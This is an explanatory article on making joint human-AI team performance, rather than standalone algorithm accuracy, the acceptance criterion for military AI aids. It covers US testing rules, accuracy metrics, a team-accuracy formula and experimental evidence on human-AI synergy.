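# Joint human-machine performance as the acceptance criterion for military AI

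## How a military AI aid is tested and accepted

Joint human-machine performance is a measure of how well people do a task with the help of software. When it is the acceptance criterion for military artificial intelligence (AI), an armed force fields a tool only after its own operators have reached a required result using it. Armed forces more often look first at the algorithm's accuracy when it runs by itself. The two results can differ, because a person and a program working together sometimes do worse than the better of them would alone.

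In the United States, the decision falls to the Department of Defense, also now called the Department of War. Its officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

### Kinds of AI aid

An AI aid gives an operator a detection, a recommendation or a plan, which the operator may accept, change or reject. This choice distinguishes an aid from an autonomous weapon, which can act without human intervention.

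Image detection has dominated military AI, largely because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded it for decades, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The best-known example is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. It detects objects in imagery and video and alerts analysts to unusual activity in near real time.

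Target prioritization aids rank what to strike. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used the language model Claude, within Palantir's Maven Smart System, to draw up and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Planning aids propose routes, divide up airspace and steer around obstacles. Language-model assistants answer questions and draft text on almost any subject, but they can also end up doing the work of the other kinds of aid, as in the Claude case.

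Nearly all recent aids of these kinds use machine learning. To build a model that recognizes trucks, developers give it a large number of examples and correct its wrong answers, and it develops its own procedure instead of following rules they wrote. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a model for images may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, most of which mean nothing to a human reader. Testers can treat older AI that follows hand-written rules as ordinary software. Reading a learned model's code tells them very little, so they have to run the model to see how it behaves.

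### Who decides, and on what evidence

A program manager develops or buys the system. A more senior official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether it may move to production or fielding. Who holds that authority is changing. In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to replace their program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who each oversee a group of related programs. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that the new executives report directly to their service's head of acquisition, can shift funding and can waive some standards. The U.S. Air Force gave its executives the new title in July 2026.

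Congress has specified by law what evidence the largest programs need. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until the service has completed initial operational testing, which cannot consist of computer modeling alone. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, must approve the test plan in writing before testing begins. Afterwards the Director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the items tested are "effective and suitable for combat". The Defense Department may not make its final production decision until Congress has that report. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test unless the department plans for them to operate or support the system in combat.

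An aid for image analysts would seldom be a major weapon program. The Director can still put a smaller program under oversight, for instance because it enables a critical combat capability. Otherwise, the duty to test comes mainly from the Department of Defense's own rules, chiefly *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). The rules vary with the acquisition pathway, the set of procedures a program follows. On the software pathway, a program must deliver its first working version within a year of receiving funds and new capabilities at least annually, and the depth of operational testing depends on how much the mission relies on each new piece. On the urgent pathway, for needs that a program can meet in under two years, part of the assessment takes place after deployment.

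Kane and Chaudhry describe a Barrier Removal Board, created under the department's January 2026 AI strategy, that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The same strategy calls for adopting the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. If only department policy requires a trial of the aid with real analysts, the board could waive that trial.

The Director's office also has fewer people to object. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 a month later, after the Secretary ordered cuts, and had risen to 45 by January 2026. It also reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The remaining staff told the auditors that they now cover programs outside their expertise, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented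 shortcomings has grown.

Slow acquisition is a real reason for the pressure to hurry evaluation. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Testing that comes late in development mostly reveals problems when redesign is expensive. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they argue that hurried evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out where it fails, and then they stop using it.

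### Developmental and operational testing

Contractors and government engineers use developmental testing to find faults while there is still time to fix them. They often test parts of a system in controlled conditions. In a typical test of an image aid, they would run the model on archived pictures and list the ones it gets wrong.

Operational testing checks whether the system works in its mission. Government testers give the version they expect to field to trained military users, who carry out realistic missions with it under combat-like conditions. Each service has an independent operational test agency that reports to the service chief, not the program manager. To test the same image aid, the agency would need working analysts with their normal training, the ordinary flow of images, other duties competing for the analysts' attention, and an adversary who hides things.

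Developmental and operational testing can overlap. Department policy encourages integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers share events and data. An operational assessment can also take place early, on a system that is not yet ready for the field. But a program cannot relabel a developmental test as operational if no typical user took part, because the definition of operational testing requires typical users.

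Operational testers mainly judge whether a system is effective and suitable. The Department of Defense instruction defines *operational effectiveness* as the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions in the conditions it will face, including enemy action. *Operational suitability* is the degree to which people can field the system and keep it in use. This covers reliability, maintenance, safety, the human interface, staffing and training. An aid that finds launchers very well but needs three extra technicians on every shift might be effective but unsuitable.

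The first definition applies effectiveness to the unit and treats the software as part of the unit's equipment. Under this wording, no result for the algorithm alone can establish effectiveness. The companion volume on AI, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), likewise distinguishes a model's accuracy from operational effectiveness, though it does not yet apply to generative AI, which includes Claude.

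### Hit rate, false alarm rate and accuracy

To score an aid that flags mobile missile launchers in satellite images, for example, testers need a set of images for which they already have the right answers, or the best answers available (the reference standard). In the simplest case, each image contains one launcher or none, and every image falls into one of four groups. If there is a launcher, the aid either flags it (a hit) or does not (a miss). If there is none, the aid either flags one anyway (a false alarm) or correctly flags nothing.

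The *hit rate* is the share of launchers that the aid flags, or hits divided by the sum of hits and misses. Engineers also call it recall, and doctors call it sensitivity. The *false alarm rate* is the share of launcher-free images that the aid flags, or false alarms divided by the sum of false alarms and correct rejections. *Accuracy* is the share of all images on which the aid is right.

Accuracy is the easiest of the three to quote and to misread. Suppose the aid has a hit rate of 88 percent and, for illustration, a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The table gives its results on two collections of 10,000 images. Half the images in one collection contain a launcher, compared with one in a hundred in the other, which is closer to what an analyst sees on a normal day.

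| | 5,000 images with a launcher | 100 images with a launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4,400 | 88 |
| Misses | 600 | 12 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Correct rejections | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | 94.6% | 15.1% |

The model is the same in both columns. Its accuracy is higher in the second, but an analyst who follows up every flag there will find nothing about five times out of six. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on that collection. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the mix of images it was measured on.

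Hit rate and false alarm rate depend on which launchers and landscapes the testers included, although they do not depend on the mix in this way. The National Academies committee said that measurements made on a collection of data are valid for operations only if the data represent the conditions of use. Representative data are hard to collect because there are few pictures of rare events and none of events that have not happened, and because conditions change after deployment. A model trained on pictures of launchers in desert may later have to detect them in snow or under a new kind of netting. The department's guidebook on developmental testing adds that small changes in input can sharply change a learned model's output, and that developers revise these models often. Both make it risky to generalize from any particular test.

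Language-model assistants probably have no single accuracy figure. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which advanced models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions.

Even a perfectly representative collection of test images would not show how well an aid works in use, because an analyst reviews each flag before it is reported to a commander. The analyst may dismiss the flag, or may trust it and stop searching the rest of the image. The model's score does not include these effects. The habit of leaving them out comes from computer vision, where researchers measured progress for years through public contests on fixed sets of pictures. In 2015 a program made fewer errors than people on the ImageNet collection of photographs, 4.94 percent against 5.1 percent, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses.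 That comparison did not measure how well a person would do with the program's help.

### An aid with three scores

In a hypothetical trial of the launcher aid, analysts working without it find 80 percent of the launchers, which is their *unaided performance*. The AI alone finds 88 percent, its *standalone performance*. Analysts working with the aid find 85 percent, the *joint performance* of the team.

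The false alarm rate is assumed to be the same in all three cases. Otherwise the hit rates would be hard to compare, because anyone can find more launchers by flagging every doubtful shape.

Analysts who can see the AI's answers can still find fewer launchers than the AI does alone. Suppose the AI flags 88 of 100 launchers. If the analysts wrongly dismiss 8 of those flags and spot 5 of the 12 launchers the AI missed, they report 85. Other combinations also give 85, so one cannot tell from the total alone which occurred.

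The team has done better than the analysts alone, which researchers call *augmentation*. It has not done better than the AI alone, so it has not achieved *synergy*, which requires outperforming both.

A developmental test of the model would produce the 88 percent figure. If the contract required an algorithm that finds at least 86 percent of launchers, the vendor has met it. An operational test of a unit equipped with the aid would produce 85 percent, which falls short of the same threshold. The officer in charge of the analysts may not care much about the threshold, since with the aid they find five more launchers in every hundred than they did before. A budget official could reply that the software finds three more than that on its own. All of them have read the figures correctly, so whether the aid passes depends on which result the acceptance criterion uses.

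## When a human-AI team does worse than its better member

The launcher aid raised the analysts' hit rate from 80 to 85 percent, but the AI alone would have reached 88 percent. This is augmentation without synergy, and experiments with people and AI show the same pattern on average. Whether a team does better than its AI alone depends on how often people reject the AI's right answers and how often they correct its wrong ones.

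### The arithmetic

Let *a* be the AI's standalone accuracy. Let *u* be the probability that the team ends up wrong when the AI is right, and *c* the probability that the team ends up right when the AI is wrong. The team can reach a right answer by keeping one the AI got right, which happens in a(1 − u) of all cases, or by correcting one it got wrong, which happens in (1 − a)c of them. Therefore

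team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − a)c − au, the cases the operators rescue minus the cases they spoil. The team beats the AI only if this difference is positive, which means

c > u × a/(1 − a)

Every image in the launcher example contains a launcher, so accuracy is the hit rate, and *a* is 0.88. Suppose *u* is 0.06 and *c* is 0.19. The team then finds 0.88 × 0.94 + 0.12 × 0.19 = 0.85 of the launchers. Out of every 100 launchers, the analysts dismiss about five that the AI flagged and spot about two of the 12 it missed. To beat the AI while still dismissing that many, they would need *c* to be above 0.06 × 0.88/0.12 = 0.44, more than double the supposed 0.19.

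The analysts described earlier, who dismissed eight correct flags and spotted five missed launchers, have a *u* of 0.09 and a *c* of 0.42. They search well but are too quick to reject flags, whereas analysts with a *c* of 0.19 mostly need practice searching images the AI did not flag.

The ratio a/(1 − a) is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one, and it rises steeply as the AI improves.

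| AI accuracy alone | Right answers per wrong answer | *c* needed to beat the AI if *u* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | above 0.09 |
| 75% | 3 | above 0.18 |
| 88% | 7.3 | above 0.44 |
| 92% | 11.5 | above 0.69 |
| 95% | 19 | impossible |

If a team rejects 6 percent of the AI's right answers (*u* = 0.06), it can't beat an AI that is more than about 94 percent accurate, because it would have to correct more errors than the AI makes. If the AI is 99 percent accurate, a team that catches every error still does worse than the AI alone if it rejects slightly more than one right answer in a hundred. A team that was more accurate than either the AI or the operators alone can therefore fall behind the AI when the model improves, even if the operators work exactly as before.

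Some reported successes are less impressive than they look. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), every group of participants beat the AI, but the AI was right only 58 percent of the time. By contrast, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies in which adding a person had lowered performance below the AI's own. They pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually so much more accurate than the people that the team had little room to outperform it.

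Augmentation is much easier to achieve. Even if the analysts in the launcher example spotted none of the launchers that the AI missed, they would find 83 percent, compared with 80 percent unaided.

The formula treats *u* and *c* as fixed, but in practice they change with the quality of the aid. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people followed automation into more errors when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that holds for AI aids, *c* tends to fall just as the required value of *c* rises.

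### Over-reliance and under-reliance

These two rates correspond closely to researchers' measures of reliance. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines under-reliance as the share of the AI's correct answers that a person rejects, and over-reliance as the share of its wrong answers that a person accepts. When there are two possible answers, *u* is under-reliance and *c* is one minus over-reliance. With more than two, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so *c* is lower than that.

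A team's performance depends on which of the AI's answers operators override, as well as how often they do so. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. The team scores 100 percent if they override only wrong answers, but 33 percent if they override only right ones.

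People who cannot tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones do best to accept them all, provided the AI is right more often than not. Suppose an AI is 88 percent accurate on a yes-or-no task, and operators reverse one answer in ten at random. Both *u* and *c* are then 0.1, and the team is right 80.4 percent of the time. Telling operators to "question the machine more" can therefore do harm when they cannot tell which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object on similar grounds to counting every accepted error as over-reliance, because the person may have misjudged how reliable the AI is or may have made the best choice available on the information shown. Training could fix the misjudgment, but improving on the best available choice requires better information on the screen.

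*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) includes case-by-case results that show both kinds of error. People judged whether each of 15 cases was cancer or benign, and the AI was right on 12. On those 12, average accuracy rose from 52 percent without the AI to 77 percent with it. On the three that the AI got wrong, accuracy fell from 57 to 27 percent, and on one cancer case it fell from 86 to 46 percent. Over all 15 cases, people scored 53 percent alone and 67 percent with the AI, while the AI alone scored 80 percent. In the formula, *u* is 0.23 and *c* is 0.27, and the team would have needed a *c* above 0.93 to beat the AI. Three AI errors are very few to estimate *c* from, but accuracy clearly fell wherever the AI was wrong. It rose wherever the AI was right, though people still rejected too many of those right answers.

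### The evidence across experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest systematic comparison of people, AI and human-AI teams from before the spread of chatbots. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These yielded 370 effect sizes. Each is a Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This puts experiments with different scoring systems on one scale, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

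The teams did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the human or the AI, whichever was better alone (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The first figure may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people. They found no signs of a similar bias in the second.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Even so, the team's improvement over people working unaided was largest when the AI was better (*g* = 0.74). An armed force that buys an AI aid because it outperforms its analysts is in this second situation.

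Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two tasks from an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same for both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI got 27 percent of cases wrong in both tasks. On the bird images, the team scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 63 percent of its errors. On the hotel reviews, the team scored four points lower, so people must have changed at least 5 percent of the AI's right answers to wrong ones and corrected too few of its errors to make up for it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since someone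 who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for correcting a program that can. But it remains a hypothesis, because the analysis compares experiments that differed in many other ways.

Synergy also differed by type of task. It was negative (−0.27) in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and positive (0.19) in creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate for creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could easily be zero. Flagging launchers and approving targets are decision tasks. Drafting a plan is more like creation, so the discouraging average may not apply to planning aids.

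Two popular remedies, having the AI explain its answers and having it display its confidence in them, made no detectable difference to team performance. In *From Text to Trust*, explanations written by a language model also did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either of two prediction tasks.

Results varied widely between experiments, and about 98 percent of the variation in synergy came from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular aid, and anyone who wants to know whether a given crew will beat a given model has to measure it.

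### Feedback and learning

One explanation for the poor average is that participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) examined how the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis had set up their tasks. In the typical study, people attended one session without practice, judged about 30 cases and were never told which of their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with that feedback.

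Synergy was *g* = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though both uncertainty intervals included zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with synergy of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Perhaps an explanation helps only after a person has seen which kinds of explanation come with wrong answers. That would also account for why explanations appeared useless in the original analysis, where most came without feedback.

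The evidence for this is thin. The favorable figure rests on 24 effect sizes, and no study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues say that only such experiments could establish the cause. However, in three datasets that recorded every trial, they found that people learned to follow a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

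### Experiments with language models

Language models are much more capable than the systems in most of those experiments, so the old average might no longer hold. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers by October 2026. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than their better member (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

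The second comparison could use only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. Checks of the agents' work covered only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern matches that of 2024 even though almost all the studies are different, so it is hard to dismiss as a product of older software.

In the new analysis, teams in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than other teams. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the new finding as a lead for further experiments. An image aid could divide the work this way, with the AI screening routine pictures and analysts concentrating on the terrain where it often fails.

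Some recent human-AI teams do outperform both members. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analyzed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right, GPT-4o 71 percent and Llama-3.1-8B 39 percent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put them ahead of the model, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

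Both models date from 2024. A current one would probably answer nearly all such questions correctly, which would make the required *c* almost unattainable. The result also seems to depend on people being able to converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to data from 1,621 people who had received fixed AI advice with an explanation and could not reply. Those teams beat both members on average, but on every question the AI got wrong they did worse than people working alone. A box drawn around a suspected launcher is fixed advice of this kind, while a language-model assistant that an officer can question is closer to the first experiment.

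*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people reviewing default judgments (court rulings against a party who did not respond) with an AI assistant generally did better than people or the AI alone, and caught most of the AI's mistakes. In a question-answering contest described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and abandoned a correct answer of their own because of the AI 1.7 percent of the time. They did so more than 10 percent of the time when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer. An officer who checks one model's output against another may gain less protection than expected if both models make the same mistakes.

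### Experiments with military participants

Few published experiments have used military participants, and it is hard to find one that measured how operators alone, the AI alone and the two together performed on the same task. Most look at whether people follow the AI's advice.

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for members of the public of similar age and education. The two groups failed to follow correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials. These percentages include trials with both right and wrong advice, so they cannot be used directly as *u* and *c* in the formula. When the advice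 was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, and the public an estimated 18.2 percent.

Military education may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the public had taken the test three years earlier, and the cadets also did better during practice. The figure for rejected advice is harder to interpret, since people may keep their answers out of confidence in them rather than distrust of the AI. Because the experimenters decided when the advice would be right, there was also no real AI whose standalone score could be compared with the cadets' scores. Cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, so what a unit hears about an aid's test record may change how the unit uses it.

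*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot a person shown on video. Some clips carried labels that imitated those of an object-detection program, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be inaccurate, and the trainees could usually see what the person was holding. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. But if operators do ignore an aid, the team will perform just as the operators would have without it, however accurate the algorithm is.

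The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations reduced this distrust. That reduction is an improvement only if the algorithm's recommendations are good.

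Planning trials have similar gaps. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's staff college that compared a 14-student staff with two students using AI agents. Such a trial doesn't show what the agents would have produced without the two students. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports on Air Force planning experiments that compared AI tools with human planners.

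### From the laboratory to trained crews

The formula applies to any crew, but values of *u* and *c* measured in a laboratory probably do not. Even experiments on military tasks often use students. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested a sonar mine-detection aid on 70 people from a Canadian university, and *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* tested a submarine periscope aid on 98 Australian undergraduates.

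Trained crews have some advantages when working with an AI aid. They know the task, and teams have tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better than the AI alone. Crews also use the same aid for months and can learn where it fails. The periscope aid was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, a pattern that a regular user would soon notice. But Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at the task and skill with the aid were only moderately correlated, so a unit's best unaided analyst may not be its best analyst with AI.

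People also learn less from experience when they don't know whether they or the AI was right. An analyst who dismisses a correct flag from the AI may never find out that there was a launcher under the netting. Training on images with known answers can provide that feedback, at least for the kinds of target the trainers thought to include.

Working conditions have the opposite effect. All 370 effect sizes in the 2024 meta-analysis came from people doing one task at a time in a laboratory or online, according to Berger and colleagues. Crews get tired, and they have radios to answer and other screens to watch, which leaves less time to check the AI's work. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an aid for detecting undersea threats did not help people while they were alert. With the aid, their detection held up as they tired, but they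 became more confident in their false alarms.

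## The argument for accepting the team rather than the algorithm

Laboratory values of *u* and *c* do not reveal how a particular crew will do with a particular aid, so advocates of joint testing want officials to measure the crew. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. A fielding decision should rest on the best available evidence of the effect in use.
2. Operators and software produce the effect of an AI aid together.
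3. Nobody can infer joint performance from standalone and unaided performance.
4. Testers can measure joint performance well enough, at a tolerable cost.

If all four premises are true, officials should decide whether to field an aid by its measured joint performance. The first three are fairly secure for most aids. The fourth depends on the quality of the trial. A separate difficulty is that armed forces keep people in the loop for reasons other than performance.

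### The effect in use

The first premise is close to existing law, which requires operational testing to show how equipment works for typical users. *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a January 2021 workshop at the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), calls for tests of AI to measure what matters to the mission, even where an algorithm's speed and precision are easier to measure.

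Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the authority making a fielding decision weighs test evidence alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A commander with no other way of finding launchers might reasonably accept an aid that fell short in its trial. The premise concerns only which evidence officials should use to judge how well the aid works, not whether they should field it.

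The second premise is true of an AI aid almost by definition, since an operator can reject its output. For example, DARPA tried more than once to automate air operations planning, in programs such as JAGUAR and RSPACE, but according to ARLIS the Air Operations Center program never adopted the tools, so the quality of their plans made no difference to operations. Anecdotally, one of the main reasons they were not adopted was that operators did not understand or trust the plans.

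The premise is weaker where software filters what the operator sees. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. A commander can reject a bad option but may never learn of a good one that the agents left out. Similarly, if an image aid discards nine in ten pictures before an analyst looks, the team also misses any target the aid missed in the discarded pictures.

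### What two separate scores leave open

The main evidence for the third premise is experiments in which teams did worse than their better member. The launcher example also shows how poorly the two separate scores predict the team's. The AI finds 88 percent of launchers and the analysts 80 percent. If they miss launchers independently, a team that reports every launcher either would have found gets 97.6 percent, while a team that reports only those both would have found gets 70.4 percent. The false alarm rates would differ too, but the separate hit rates alone are compatible with any team hit rate between those two figures.

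A panel at the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul used a similar example. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a system with 95 percent AI reliability may do worse in use than one with 90 percent, if people struggle to make up for the errors of the more reliable system. By the formula for team accuracy, if operators never reject a right answer, the team with the 90 percent system does better only if it catches more than half of that system's errors. The share it needs to catch rises with the share of errors the other team catches. If the other team catches 40 percent, for example, it needs to catch more than 70 percent. But if the team with the 95 percent system rejects 6 percent of the system's right answers and catches none of its errors, it scores 89.3 percent. The team with the 90 percent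 system then does better even if it catches no errors, as long as it rejects no right answers.

Engineers often infer how a whole system will behave from tests of its parts, which saves much testing. Richard and colleagues give two conditions for this to work. Each part must behave in the assembled system much as it did on its own, and the engineers must know in advance how the parts will interact. They argue that groups of AI agents violate both conditions, because each agent works from whatever the previous one produced. An analyst with an aid arguably violates them too, because the analyst searches an image that already has boxes drawn on it, and no specification fixes how far the analyst will defer to the boxes.

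*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulated an unmanned vehicle crossing a minefield. The study held the AI's technical performance constant and changed only the human's role, for example from approving the AI's classifications to handling cases that the AI passed on. This changed the results significantly, and some combinations did not fall between the human-only and AI-only results. However, the operators were also simulated. The simulated approver grew more willing to accept the AI's answers after each correct one and 20 percent stricter after hitting a mine. The simulation therefore shows that the human's role can matter, but not how much it would matter with soldiers.

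Their later article (2026) in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), extends the simulation to 21 arrangements. It also cites Griner's 2012 study of drone routing. When people marked general areas and an algorithm planned a path through them, results were worse than with human planning alone. When the algorithm drew the path and people edited it, results were about as good as with human planning, and improved as the environment became harder.

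The third premise has an exception when operators accept everything the AI produces, because joint performance then equals the AI's standalone performance. But somebody has to observe operators using the AI to know that they do this.

### Whether a trial is good enough

Joint results depend on who took part and how much training they had. The West Point cadets, for instance, followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public did. A trial with one unit may therefore be a poor guide to another unit's results. This makes testing harder, but the results vary because the aid does help some units more than others. The algorithm's score is stable only because it doesn't measure that difference.

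One response is to tie the result to a specific combination of people and software, as *READY or Not* (2026) proposes for AI agents in companies. Evaluators report that combination's reliability, oversight burden and operating cost. They also either measure how often human review succeeds or state that their figure is an assumption.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Helmer and colleagues say that testers might get tens of participants at best for most systems, whereas AI usually needs a very large number of test cases. Testing the whole system does not help if the result is mostly noise. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating AI agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A trial that noisy would not satisfy the fourth premise.

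Trials may also fail to predict combat. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the Air Force, says that users will encounter surprises in operations regardless of prior testing. It describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that emerged only in the field. This example counts against relying on accuracy, and also against relying on a joint trial held in a quiet room with good images.

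An unrealistic joint trial could mislead officials more than an algorithm's score would. Rested analysts with plenty of time will probably catch more of the AI's errors than tired ones under attack, and officials may trust the trial's result more because real operators produced it. The case for joint testing is therefore strongest when the trial includes the workload, interruptions and deception that operators would face.

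### Cost and delay

Component tests are much cheaper than trials with operators. Engineers can run a model on the same pictures every night and compare each version with the last. Operators cannot repeat a trial that often, and they remember the pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for standardized component tests, which let the Pentagon compare models, track progress and find gaps in performance.

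Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want AI researchers to shift their attention to human-AI teams, but accept that working with people is slower and more expensive. They would screen systems with standalone benchmarks, refine them with cheaper substitutes for real users, and mostly reserve trials with real participants for systems close to deployment. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) suggests another way to save time and money. Researchers run a small pilot set of tasks with people alone, AI alone and the two together, then use the results to choose which further tasks are worth repeating with people alone or AI alone.

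The armed forces can already bring together the people needed for joint testing. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* describes a two-week event in Las Vegas that brought operational personnel together with developers and compared machines with human-only teams. Early tests of human-machine teaming can also save money, and the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing calls them critical to avoiding costly rework.

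Delay is harder to dismiss, because units go without a useful aid during a trial. The Pentagon wants faster testing even in peacetime, and the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024), a study by outside advisers, was commissioned partly to find ways to achieve it.

A rough calculation shows when a trial is worth the delay. Suppose an aid will either raise a unit's hit rate by five points or lower it by five, the unit would use it for 24 months, and a one-month trial would reveal which it does. By waiting for the trial, the unit loses one month of improvement if the aid works and avoids 24 months of harm if it doesn't. The trial is therefore worth the delay if the chance of harm is above one in 25. But if the unit would notice the harm and drop the aid after three months without a trial, the chance has to be above one in four.

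Most aids in the published experiments improved people's performance, so the chance of harm may often be small. But analysts seldom learn which launchers they missed, so a harmful aid could stay in use for a long time. Rushing also carries risks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warns that troops would find out on the battlefield that systems do not work as intended, and that the adversary would try to counter those systems.

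Wartime urgency can justify fielding an aid provisionally and testing it in use, especially if its failures are easy to see and do little damage. But urgency does not make the algorithm's score better evidence of what the aid will do.

### Responsibility for the decision

Armed forces also keep people in control because someone has to be accountable for the use of force. *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* (Singh and Szajnfarber) calls human control a new policy prescription, citing the EU AI Act and a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

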